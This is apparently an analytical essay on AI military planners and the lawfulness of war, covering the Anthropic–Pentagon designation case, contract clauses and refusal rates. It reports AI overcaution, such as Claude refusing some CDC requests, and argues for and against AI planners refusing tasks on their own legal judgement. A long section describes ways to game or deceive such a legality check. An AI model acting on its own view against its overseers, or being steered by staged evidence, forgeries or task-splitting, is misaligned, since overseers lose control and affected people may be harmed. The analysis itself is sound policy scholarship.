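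The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. In one case described in Judge Lin's order, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

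Under the majority's reading, a model's trained refusals can make its developer a security risk whatever the reason for them. A company that trained a planner to refuse unlawful wars could therefore receive the same designation, which could discourage developers from adding a legality check on their own initiative. A check that the government ordered would not carry this risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree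 to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" clause lets a military customer use a model for anything the law permits, but it doesn't specify which law applies, so it may not rule out a war that violates international law. A US president can have constitutional authority to order an operation that violates the UN Charter. The Justice Department's lawyers approved the Venezuela raid under the Constitution and reached no conclusion about the Charter. American courts have generally declined to directly enforce the Charter's ban on force, so a company that sued over an illegal war would probably lose if its contract required only "lawful" use.

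The word "use" is unclear too, because it could mean the task or the war that the task serves. If it means the task, a Pentagon lawyer could truthfully call a fuel schedule lawful even if the schedule supported an illegal invasion.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the government is the first and often the only party to interpret the clause when the system is used. A contractor that disagrees can start a dispute, but under ordinary federal contracts it usually has to keep working in the meantime. If it wins, it usually gets money, months or years later, when the war might be over.

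OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. The agreement permits any lawful use and addresses autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by referring to existing laws and policies. Anthropic had wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. Tillipman thinks the two approaches differ mainly in who has the power to interpret the limits, and that OpenAI's agreement leaves that power with the government.

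OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today", which should protect it if the government later rewrites them. That would not help much with the law on going to war, where new readings emerge while the text stays the same. In April 2026, for example, the State Department defended the Iran war with a new reading of necessity, although the text of Article 51 had not changed.

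A clause that covered the lawfulness of a war could be short. It would name the UN Charter, require both the operation and the task to comply with it, and name someone other than the customer to settle disputes. The Pentagon refused two much narrower limits from Anthropic, so it is hard to imagine the Pentagon signing this.

### Refusal rates and the developers' own rules

The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it signed. An army has good reason to want few refusals, since many of them are mistakes, like those at the public health agency. But a refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Suppose a contract allows a planner to refuse at most 1 percent of requests, and in an ordinary week it refuses 20 out of 10,000. In the week before an unlawful invasion,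 2,000 of the 10,000 requests are preparations for it, and a planner with a perfect legality check refuses those as well. Its refusal rate rises to about 20 percent, which breaches the contract even though the additional refusals are correct.

Civilian agencies may go further. Tillipman reports that the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. A supplier could argue that refusing to serve an illegal war is based on the law, not its own policy, but that would again raise the question of who interprets the law.

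Developers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes the values it wants the model to have. The D.C. Circuit quotes one of the company's founders, who says this training teaches Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect privacy and political freedom. The version published in January 2026 allows Claude to decline tasks it finds sufficiently unethical, as a "conscientious objector". It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

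Anthropic's constitution has no test for whether a war is lawful. A model trained on it might refuse to plan an obvious conquest, but that would depend on the model's own judgement of the case, which neither the army nor the public could predict from the document. The constitution also does not fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, and the Pentagon has mostly used versions called Claude Gov.

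The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ruled out helping with three of the four crimes that the International Criminal Court can try: genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It left out the fourth, aggression. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026.

### Should a company have a veto?

A developer could write the missing rule itself and apply it to every customer, but it would be poorly placed to judge a real war by that rule. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, nor can it read the risk scores that its monitoring software for Claude Gov records. OpenAI may see more, because it says that its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud and that it controls the software that monitors them. Even so, it would see requests for fuel and maps, and would have to learn about the diplomacy from the news.

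The company's incentives do not depend on whether a war is lawful either. Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), while OpenAI won a contract on the day Anthropic lost its own. This gives a supplier a strong reason to find its customers' wars lawful. But refusing can also attract support and users. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. A company under such pressure might refuse to serve a lawful war because the public disliked it.

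The main argument against a private veto is that voters can remove a government that fights a foolish war or fails to defend them, but they cannot remove a company's chief executive. If the company is wrong, people in the country under attack suffer the consequences. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a handful of executives could decide whether dozens of countries may use them to defend themselves.

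Something like this has already happened without AI. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, so his refusal was wrongful, and nobody in Ukraine could overrule him.

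An AI system might also refuse in the middle of an operation. The appeals court majority in Washington took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. It held that the president and the defence secretary must weigh that risk against the others, in a passage quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. When the court declined to suspend the designation in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

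Most of these objections are weaker when a company refuses to sell, because the army finds out before it depends on the product and can buy from someone else. Even Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. He objects only to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a product the military depends on. But refusing to sell withholds help from a government's lawful wars as well as its unlawful ones.

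In practice, even a company's freedom not to sell is limited. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its powers to keep the model if the company had told the military to stop using it. Henderson's warning about the next supplier supports the same conclusion. A company that can neither set conditions nor withdraw has no veto, and its published principles will not restrain a war.

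### Should a government judge its own war?

Thayer objects to private control over *lawful* uses, so his objection does not cover a check that blocks only unlawful ones. To oppose such a check, he would have to say that the government decides which of its own wars are lawful.

The government knows the most about the war. It has the intelligence and the record of negotiations, and it knows the real purpose of the operation, while a planner or a developer would mostly have to guess at these. It also answers to its voters, and usually to a parliament. But the lawyers who assess the war's legality generally work for the people who want it, and the government gains the most from a finding that the war is lawful. Such a finding helps to keep allies supportive and soldiers willing to fight, and it may one day help to keep the country's leaders out of court.

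International law has long denied states the final say on whether their own wars are lawful. At Nuremberg, the defence argued that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to invade Norway to protect itself. The judges rejected this in 1946, holding that others must be able to investigate and rule on a claim of self-defence if international law is to have any force. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ likewise called necessity an objective test.

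The argument from elections also covers fewer cases than it seems to. An election gives a government authority over its own citizens, but not over the people it invades, who had no vote. Many armies that buy AI systems serve governments that did not win a meaningful election. A developer that accepted every government's word about its own wars would have had to accept Russia's in February 2022. If the developer trusted only elected governments, it would have to decide which elections were fair, which is another political judgement by a private company.

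Supporters of the Pentagon's position have a good reply, which is that a state under attack has to act first and justify itself later. On this view, the government makes the first judgment about whether its war is lawful, though not the final one, and software that refuses during the fighting takes that first decision away from it. The Nuremberg judges ruled after the war, on a full record, and nothing in their judgment suggests that a supplier should have stopped the German army's trains. The weakness of this reply is that later judgments are rare, and in most wars where the attacker is powerful, the government's own judgment is the only official one ever made.

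Both arguments seem largely right. A company lacks the knowledge and standing to decide whether a country may fight, while a government has both but cannot be impartial. The shortcomings of one do not show that the other should have the final say, so it makes sense to look for someone independent of both.

### Courts and legislatures

Judges come closest to that description. They hear both sides, give reasons in public, and can examine secret evidence in private. In the United States, federal judges serve for life. They have little to gain from finding a war lawful, but they are very reluctant to rule on the question, as Watada found. In 2016 an American army captain, Nathan Smith, asked a federal court to decide whether Congress had properly authorised the war against Islamic State. The court dismissed his case, partly because it considered this a political question. The Congressional Research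 Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* cites the case and notes that such dismissals leave little binding precedent on when a president may act alone.

Some of this judicial reluctance could change. In *The Supreme Court and the Long-Term Drift of the War Powers*, Vladeck blames "highly debatable (and relatively modern)" rulings, rather than the Constitution itself, for the difficulty of using the law to stop a president from going to war. Earlier judges were bolder. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), according to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay damages for seizing a neutral ship on the president's orders. Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but the president's orders extended this to ships coming from them.

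*Little* suggests how a court could supervise a legality check. Congress had given the judges a rule they could compare with the captain's orders, so they did not have to decide whether the conflict with France was just or lawful. If Congress specified by law which operations an AI planner may support, a judge could apply that law in much the same way. Speed would still be a problem. The appeals court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited timetable. In April it had declined to suspend the designation while the case was pending, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

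A legislature can act faster, and its decision is easy for software to read. Germany's parliament has to approve armed missions abroad, so a German planner could check for the vote. Legislators answer to voters and can question ministers, though they depend on the government for most of the facts. Their stake in the result varies. In a parliamentary system, the majority usually wants its government to survive, but its members sometimes vote against the government anyway. In August 2013 the House of Commons rejected British strikes on Syria by 285 votes to 272, and the prime minister accepted the result.

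American law once gave Congress a similar role. In another early case that SCOTUSblog discusses, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the Constitution vests the "whole powers of war" in Congress. Goldsmith's interview with a former Pentagon general counsel, *Jeh Johnson on Presidential War Powers and Congressional Retreat*, covers how that power has eroded, with the war in Iran as a current example. A 1973 law generally requires presidents to end hostilities after 60 days if Congress has not approved them, but presidents have often found ways around it. A planner that enforced the limit would stop after 60 days without that approval, roughly as the law intends, though an army in the field would strongly object.

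However, a vote shows only that a country has authorised a war under its own constitution. The planner would have refused to help with the Venezuela raid, which went ahead without a vote in Congress, but would have helped to invade Iraq in 2003, because Congress had approved that war in October 2002. If most international lawyers are right, both operations were unlawful, so a rule based on votes would have given the right answer on Venezuela and the wrong one on Iraq. Such a rule can check a president or prime minister who acts alone, but not a legislature that wants an illegal war.

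### An international body

An international body could apply the UN Charter directly. It would not answer to voters or have an army to supply, and it could hear from the country under attack, which none of the other candidates has to do. Its members could still have their own interests. The Security Council is made up of governments with allies and enemies, while judges and independent experts are freer to follow the evidence. All of them depend on states for secret information, which states with more to hide are less likely to share.

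The fuel planner has nine days before the brigades cross the border. The Security Council can act in that time if no permanent member vetoes. In 2022 the ICJ took eighteen days to order Russia to suspend its operations in Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. A planner designed to obey the Court would have stopped at that point, which is an advantage over relying on the government to comply.

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved. In December 2003 it asked about the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. The Court answered in July 2004 and rejected Israel's self-defence argument in a short passage. The opinion took seven months, which is fast for the Court but far too slow for an army that is about to move.

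Independent experts are not much quicker when they are thorough. After Russia and Georgia fought for five days in August 2008, the European Union appointed a fact-finding mission under the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, which published its report thirteen months after the war. It found that Georgia's shelling of Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, was unjustified, and that Russia's response had gone far beyond reasonable defence. Planners on either side could have used both findings only if they had received them during the fighting.

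A standing panel could work faster if it gave provisional opinions before the record was complete. States would agree in advance to accept its opinions for their AI systems, much as McMahan's proposed court would advise soldiers. The panel could assess the public case for the war without seeing the fuel schedule, and say within a few days whether the government had shown any lawful ground. But this would work only once a war was public, because neither a government planning a surprise invasion nor a defender planning a surprise counterattack would tell the panel. It would therefore usually miss the period before the fighting, when a refusal does the most good.

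Powerful states would have little reason to join. A government that calls a domestic company's two conditions an attempted veto is unlikely to give foreigners a veto. Countries that buy their AI systems abroad have less choice, because the seller's government can require them to join as a condition of the sale.

Arms exporters already limit how buyers may use their weapons. The US Arms Export Control Act lets other countries use American weapons only for certain purposes, including legitimate self-defence. After Turkey used such weapons to invade Cyprus in 1974, Congress imposed an arms embargo that lasted from February 1975 until 1978. A government could sell AI planners on similar terms, so that it, rather than the buyer, would decide whether the buyer's war was lawful. It could draw on its own intelligence and would not be judging its own decision to fight. But it would probably be lenient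 with useful allies, as President Ford's administration wanted to be with Turkey. The condition also wouldn't apply to the United States or China, which build most of the leading models and have no foreign seller to set terms for them.

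## How the rule could be gamed

A legality check is useful only if people with a stake in the verdict can't easily manipulate it. The government that deploys the system has the most opportunities to do so, because it supplies the evidence and describes the tasks. Its enemy has fewer opportunities but could gain a great deal from one mistaken refusal. Most of the methods of manipulation are older than computers, and some of the clearest examples date from 1939.

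### Staged and disputed attacks

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen with Polish sympathies whom they had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Hitler told the Reichstag that Polish soldiers had fired on German territory and that his army was returning fire.

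That November the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers at Mainila, a village on the Soviet side of the border. Finland replied that its border guards had seen the shots come from Soviet territory, and proposed a joint inquiry. The Soviet Union invaded four days after the incident. Historians generally believe that the Soviet side staged the shelling.

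An AI planner in either army would have received apparently good evidence of an armed attack, including a time, a place and casualties. At Gleiwitz there was a real body. The lie was about who the attackers were, which is enough to change the verdict at the start of the self-defence test.

The rest of the test gives some protection. Even if Finland had fired the shells, four deaths in a border village would not justify invading the whole country. The planner could also find evidence of the lie in its own records. Hitler had first ordered the invasion of Poland for 26 August, five days before the raid on the radio station, so a planner that had spent the month scheduling fuel for the advance would have had dated evidence that the decision came before the "attack". But armies also prepare for wars they hope to avoid, so early planning is only weak evidence. A government willing to stage a much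 bloodier attack might also satisfy the test's questions about necessity and proportionality.

Outside confirmation would be a better defence. If a state refused a joint inquiry, as the Soviet Union did, a check could count that against it. This would suit a slow crisis, but a country under bombardment has no time to invite inspectors.

The Gulf of Tonkin report of 1964 was a different kind of failure, because nobody staged an attack. North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* on 2 August. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, soon warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day anyway, and on 7 August Congress gave him broad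 authority to use force.

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, concluded in a study released in 2005 that the second attack never happened. He found that the agency had left most of the relevant intercepts out of its reports, and thought that analysts had made a mistake and then selected evidence to fit it. A planner that received only the finished reports would have found them consistent with each other. Giving it the raw intercepts and Herrick's message would help, but the agency that made the mistake would probably decide which intercepts to hand over.

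### Renaming the war

A legality check that ran only when someone mentioned a war could be avoided by calling the war something else. Japan called its 1937 invasion of China an "incident", and China did not formally declare war until 1941. Both had reason to avoid the word "war", because an American neutrality law required the president to stop arms sales to both sides once he found that they were at war. President Roosevelt never made that finding.

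Russia calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", and in March 2022 it introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its armed forces. A Russian staff officer asking for a fuel schedule would therefore use the official name. The American government described its raid on Venezuela as law enforcement, which might lead a system to look for an arrest warrant instead of an armed attack.

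Some military operations resemble police work. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) describes how states fighting armed groups now choose targets because of what particular people have done, using records of their movements, relatives and finances. A request to track one named man in a foreign city might look the same whether the plan is to help the local police arrest him or to attack without that country's permission. Governments also use mild names for lawful wars. In 1950 President Truman accepted the phrase "police action" for the defence of South Korea, which the Security Council had called on UN members to support.

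The best defence is to ignore what the operation is called. The UN Charter bans "force" rather than "war", and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to any armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies that it is at war. A legality check could likewise run whenever an operation would send forces into another country or strike targets there.

A government could claim that the country it invaded had consented. The day after invading Finland, the Soviet Union recognised a new "people's government" of Finnish communists in the border town of Terijoki. It signed a treaty with this government and told the League of Nations that it was not at war with Finland. A system that searched for an invitation would have found a signed treaty. To reject it, the system would have needed information showing that the real Finnish government was still in Helsinki and controlled most of the country.

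A state can also give a single task a misleading name. In early 2022, Russia said its troops near Ukraine were on exercises, which need no legal justification on a state's own territory. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that the purpose a user states can affect whether models refuse military requests. A planner could compare the stated purpose with the task, since a plan for an exercise normally includes fuel for the journey home. But this check could miss an attack if the army planned a real exercise and changed its orders on the last day.

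### Dividing the work

A government could also split the preparations among so many systems that none of them could recognise an invasion, even if each had a true description of its own task. One would schedule fuel for a single brigade, another would look up the weight limits of bridges, and a third would translate road signs.

Suppose a planning system estimates a 5 percent chance that its army is preparing to invade a neighbour. A request that is 1.2 times as likely before an invasion as in ordinary times should raise that estimate to about 6 percent. Twenty independent requests like this should raise it to about 67 percent. But if the requests were split among twenty separate systems, each system's estimate would reach only about 6 percent, and none would have much reason to check whether an invasion would be lawful.

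Armies divide information like this for good reasons. In October 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations to attack Israeli forces in the occupied Sinai as an exercise, and most of its soldiers reportedly learned of the attack only on the day it began. Egypt was trying to recover its own territory, and lawyers disagree about whether the attack was lawful. A state with a much clearer right of self-defence would also want to hide a counterattack, so secrecy is not a reliable sign that a war is unlawful.

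A legality check could work around the division of a campaign into small tasks by judging the whole campaign instead. A senior commander would sign a statement of the campaign's purpose and legal basis, and every request would refer to it. The verdict on the campaign would then apply to each task. The commander could lie, but investigators would later know who had lied and when.

A system that combined all the requests would catch more, because it would not depend on the commander's honesty. It would also hold nearly the whole war plan, and an enemy who broke into it would learn all of that at once. Few armies would accept that risk. Even if one did, its staff could do the most revealing parts of the work by hand.

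### Choosing the law and the supplier

A government that doesn't misrepresent the facts can still try to sway the model by giving it a favorable legal opinion. In October 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that force against Iraq would be consistent with international law. Most international lawyers disagreed, but a model given the signed opinion, with its citations, as an official document might treat it as binding, much as GPT-4o followed whichever precedent it was given in the war-crimes appeal.

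A simple defence would be to reject legal opinions that do not address international law. That would exclude the Justice Department's memorandum on Venezuela, which reached no conclusion on the subject, but not its opinion on Iraq. A stronger defence would be to treat every government opinion as one side's argument and give the system the other side's case too. Someone would still have to choose who wrote the opposing case, and a small country under threat may have neither the time nor the lawyers to match a long American opinion.

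A government could also wait until it knew the facts and then choose, from the sixteen possible rule sets for self-defence, one that allowed its war. Parliament could prevent this by requiring the government to publish its reading of the law in advance and apply the same reading to its enemies. A state that adopts a low threshold for an armed attack, for instance, would have to accept that its own border raids give its neighbours a right to respond. But the law develops, so the government would need some way to amend its reading, and it could do so shortly before a war.

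If a system still refuses, the government can replace it. The Pentagon's reported request for "minimal refusal rates" shows that a customer may look for a system that rarely refuses from the start. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) objects that today's models refuse many legitimate military questions. The objection is fair, but if an army buys a model because it never refuses, that model cannot serve as a check on legality.

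Replacing a system can take months, as the Pentagon's dependence on Claude during the Iran war suggests, but a government planning a war well ahead can change suppliers first. A law imposing the same check on every supplier would make this harder, though a state could still build its own model or adapt one that anyone can download.

### A favourable verdict as legal cover

A government has no reason to evade a legality check that its war passes, and can publish the result instead. A minister could tell parliament that an impartial system had studied the evidence and found the war lawful, without mentioning that the ministry had chosen the evidence.

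People may give such a verdict too much weight. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that language models can be confidently wrong, and that designing them to keep users engaged can encourage deference instead of scrutiny. Members of parliament would probably never see the file, so they would be at even greater risk of automation bias than the officials Roscini has in mind.

The government could also keep trying until it got the answer it wanted. Suppose a system wrongly approves an unlawful war 10 percent of the time. If officials submit ten versions of the file and the errors are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one version will pass. They could then publish that verdict and withhold the rest. A permanent record of every attempt would reveal this if someone outside the ministry could read it.

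A favourable verdict should also have no legal weight. Its only effect would be to let the planner schedule fuel. Deeks and colleagues point out that a state is responsible for what its algorithms do, as it is for its human agents. They doubt that anyone would accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to". They also expect a state to test an algorithm before using it, learn its limits and monitor it afterwards.

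These duties could themselves give a government an excuse for an unlawful war. Deeks and colleagues accept that an algorithm, like a person, may make a mistake without the state being legally responsible, because the duty of care concerns the process and not the result. A government that had tested its system thoroughly could therefore say that it had done all the law required. This should not excuse an unlawful war under the ICJ's objective test of necessity, but the Court might not rule for years, and the government mainly needs the excuse to work before it invades.

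Phillips describes a case in which a government could deny that it decided to attack. A state deploys an autonomous weapon in peacetime and tells it to watch for threats from armed groups. The system detects one, concludes that diplomacy cannot stop it, and attacks before any official has time to respond. Phillips asks who went to war, and argues that such a system cannot meet the traditional requirement that a legitimate authority start the war, because the public in whose name it fights has no chance to veto the attack. The legal answer is clearer, since the state deployed the weapon and is responsible for it.

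### Evidence planted by an enemy

False evidence can also make a system refuse to help a country that is defending itself. Roscini notes that an enemy could tamper with the data an AI system learns from, or use forged videos and disguised internet addresses to make it detect an attack that is not coming. An enemy could similarly make the defender look like the aggressor by forging an order to invade first, or a recording in which the defender's officers admit to shelling their own village. Such a confession could seem believable because states have staged attacks on themselves before, as Germany did at Gleiwitz and the Soviet Union did at Mainila.

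A single forged document could make the system stop helping. Suppose an AI planner puts the chance that its country's war is lawful at 60 percent and refuses to help if that estimate falls below 25 percent. It then receives a forged order and takes it as genuine. A real order of that kind would be five times as likely to turn up in an unlawful war as in a lawful one, so the planner's estimate falls to about 23 percent and it stops scheduling fuel.

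In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. People with internet access could see his denial within minutes. A planner on a closed network might receive the forgery in an intelligence file and the denial days later or not at all.

Deeks and colleagues suggest, among other safeguards, designing the system to give priority to reliable intelligence sources, which would make an enemy's forgeries less effective. However, most of the sources an army considers reliable belong to its own government, which is also the party best placed to stage an attack. If the system trusts outside evidence less, its own government can deceive it more easily, while giving that evidence more weight helps the enemy.

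Requiring confirmation from both kinds of source before a refusal would reduce the risk to a lawful defender, but it would also let an aggressor prevent a refusal by withholding its own evidence. A human reviewer might sometimes spot an enemy's forged evidence, but during an invasion even a day's delay for review could make the forgery worth the effort.

### Provoking a war with a third state

Deeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit an automated defence to start a war between two countries that have no quarrel. The attacker takes control of computers in a third state and uses them to launch a cyber attack on its victim. The victim's defensive system traces the attack to those computers and strikes back. If the computers run a power grid, the response damages the third state's electricity supply. The third state may then retaliate, which would put it at war with the victim.

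The attacker can make this more likely by first planting fake communications in both countries that suggest military planning, releasing forged recordings of their leaders, and using automated accounts to make the public debate more hostile. A self-defence algorithm may draw on all of these sources, so the deception could raise its estimate of the danger just as the cyber attack arrives. Deeks and colleagues note that armies have long pretended to be someone else, but think machine learning makes the trick more likely to be tried and more likely to work.

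A legality check might not stop the fighting. The victim's system would find that an attack had come from computers in the third state. The third state's system would find that a foreign country had damaged its power grid without provocation. Both systems could approve a military response, and only the victim's would be wrong.

The victim's system could demand better proof of who was behind the attack, as the ICJ did in *Oil Platforms*, but proof takes time. Deeks and colleagues point out that South Korea needed several weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea. They recommend that automated systems use the smallest response that would stop the attack and alert a human who can take over. A larger response would need a decision by political and military leaders.

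This would probably prevent most accidental wars, but even a small response can do serious damage if the attacker has chosen a hospital's computers. It also doesn't resolve a hard case from Deeks and colleagues, in which software on servers in one country is causing deadly explosions in another. The host government denies writing the software, and nobody can prove otherwise, but it refuses to shut the servers down. Deeks and colleagues leave open whether the victim may fire a missile at the servers without knowing who attacked it. A programmer would have to give the system an answer even though lawyers haven't agreed on one.

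### When a forecast counts as an attack

A change in the law could also make deception unnecessary. If lawyers accepted a machine's prediction as proof of a future attack, a state could satisfy the test for self-defence long before its enemy had done anything. Grimal and Pollard, who also want robots to refuse unlawful orders, propose something close to this in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity* (2023).

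Under the usual rules, a state cannot easily show that force is its last resort against a threat that is years away, because it still has time to try alternatives. Grimal and Pollard would have the machine assess necessity as it will stand in the future. In their example, a system in 2021 considers a threat that may materialise in 2029. They argue that acting early can count as a last resort if the system has worked through every possible move and found that nothing else will prevent the attack. They compare this to a chess program that calculates from the opening to the end of the game.

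Grimal and Pollard attach conditions to early action. The system must first identify a credible threat that breaches the UN Charter. It may act only against military targets, and any expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. It must also consider the aftermath, including whether anyone could repair the damage. They believe these conditions would protect civilians better than waiting for a war, because the system would act early only where this was likely to do less harm.

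Most of the article concerns propaganda and other attempts to influence people. For example, if a system concluded that a foreign leader would one day start a war, it might encourage that country's people to overthrow the leader. Grimal and Pollard call this "self-defense by proxy". They only briefly consider whether a system should be able to authorise direct force when nothing else would work, and they leave the question open. They acknowledge that current technology cannot predict every outcome, but argue that the law should prepare for systems that predict much better.

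Roscini replies that this treats a probability as a certainty. International politics has countless variables, unlike chess, which has two players and a fixed set of moves. Even a perfect forecast of an attack would not prove that force was necessary, because waiting longer gives a state more opportunity to find a peaceful solution. The target might also have done nothing unlawful by the time of the strike. Roscini accepts that AI can show leaders several possible futures, but not which one will happen.

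A system's accuracy can also sound more reassuring than it should. Suppose there are 2,000 crises and 20 of them will lead to an attack. A system that is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, would correctly predict 19 of the attacks. It would also wrongly predict an attack in 99 of the other 1,980 crises. If a state struck first after every warning, about 84 percent of its strikes would hit a country that was not going to attack. The state might never discover this, because after a strike nobody can observe what the other country would have done.

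Downey (2023), in *Algorithmic predictions and pre-emptive violence*, notes that pre-emptive strikes and AI both depend on prediction, so combining them can seem almost inevitable. He argues that people should question the combination because its results can be irreparable. To guard against it, a legality check could let a forecast justify diplomacy or stronger defences, but never count as an attack. The system would then look for something the enemy had done, such as issuing orders or moving missiles into position. A government that accepts the "last window of opportunity" test would object that these signs may come too late. If it programmed that test into the system, forecasts would again help decide whether the government could strike.

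### Which methods would also defeat a human lawyer?

A lawyer who received the false reports from Gleiwitz or the Gulf of Tonkin would be little better placed than an AI system to judge whether the war was lawful. Lord Goldsmith also had to rely on his government for the facts about Iraq. A government can keep the question from lawyers, too, by dividing the work, since a military lawyer who reviews one strike at a time is not responsible for judging the war. It can also choose among its lawyers, much as it can choose among models, and publish only the opinion it likes.

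Renaming a war is less likely to fool lawyers, because any competent one knows that the UN Charter bans force whatever a government calls it. A good language model should also account for this. A simple program that starts checking only when the word "war" appears is easier to fool.

A lawyer who finds a request suspicious can also phone a colleague or ask to see the original intercepts. Elizabeth Wilmshurst resigned over the Iraq war, and the public later learned from her resignation letter that the Foreign Office's lawyers had disagreed with the war. A model cannot contact anyone unless its designers have made that possible, and officials can delete an answer they don't like.

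Machines create new risks mostly because they act fast and can be copied. Two automated defences could exchange attacks before any lawyer had learned of the first. A forged document that fools one copy of an AI planner could fool all of them, whereas an enemy would have trouble deceiving every legal adviser in an army at once. Forecasting software also attaches precise numbers to an old argument for striking first, and few ministers will feel able to challenge them.

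Governments could also rehearse their case on a private copy of the legality check. Before the war, officials could test hundreds of versions, find out which facts changed the verdict, and submit only the version that passed. Rehearsing like this was never practical with people, because a lawyer shown ten versions of the same case would remember the first nine and could later reveal them. A record of the official system's requests would not show the rehearsals, because they would have taken place on another copy.

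## Checking from outside that the rule is applied

Officials who can rehearse their case on a private copy of a legality check could also show inspectors one copy and use another in the war. An outsider checking whether an army follows the rule has to establish three things: that its system has a legality check, that the model in use is the one that was examined, and that the verdicts are sound.

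Suppose an inspector visits the headquarters that runs the fuel planner. She finds a legality check in the software and confirms that the model is the one her colleagues tested last year. She then reads the last 200 verdicts, and every one is "lawful". The army may have spent the year fighting one lawful war, or the planner may approve everything, and she can't tell which from what she has found. To judge the verdicts, she would need the facts behind them and a view of the law.

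Testing the planner on past wars would help a little. Suppose an auditor has 20 wars with settled answers and the planner gets them all right. A planner that is wrong one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would need about 300 such wars and no mistakes. Nobody has that many. The auditor could add invented wars, but someone would have to decide the right answer to each.

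### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers typically consider whether troops can aim the weapon at a military target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a treaty bans it.

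The article covers "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state. Read literally, that could include the UN Charter's ban on force. But reviewers examine a weapon years before anyone knows which war it will be used in. The law on going to war is also the same for every weapon, so a rifle that passes review is still a lawful weapon when an invader uses it. Roscini quotes the ICJ's remark that the Charter's provisions on force "do not refer to specific weapons".

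Reviewers might never examine the fuel planner, since many states would not count logistics software as a weapon, means or method of warfare. If they did, they could confirm that it had a legality check, though Article 36 gives them no reason to insist on one. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews under the Pentagon's Law of War Program, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. Foreign governments and journalists have no right to see the results of those reviews either.

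### The Pentagon's directive

That policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. "Relevant personnel" most naturally means the department's own staff and contractors, so a court or another state could not rely on this requirement to get access.

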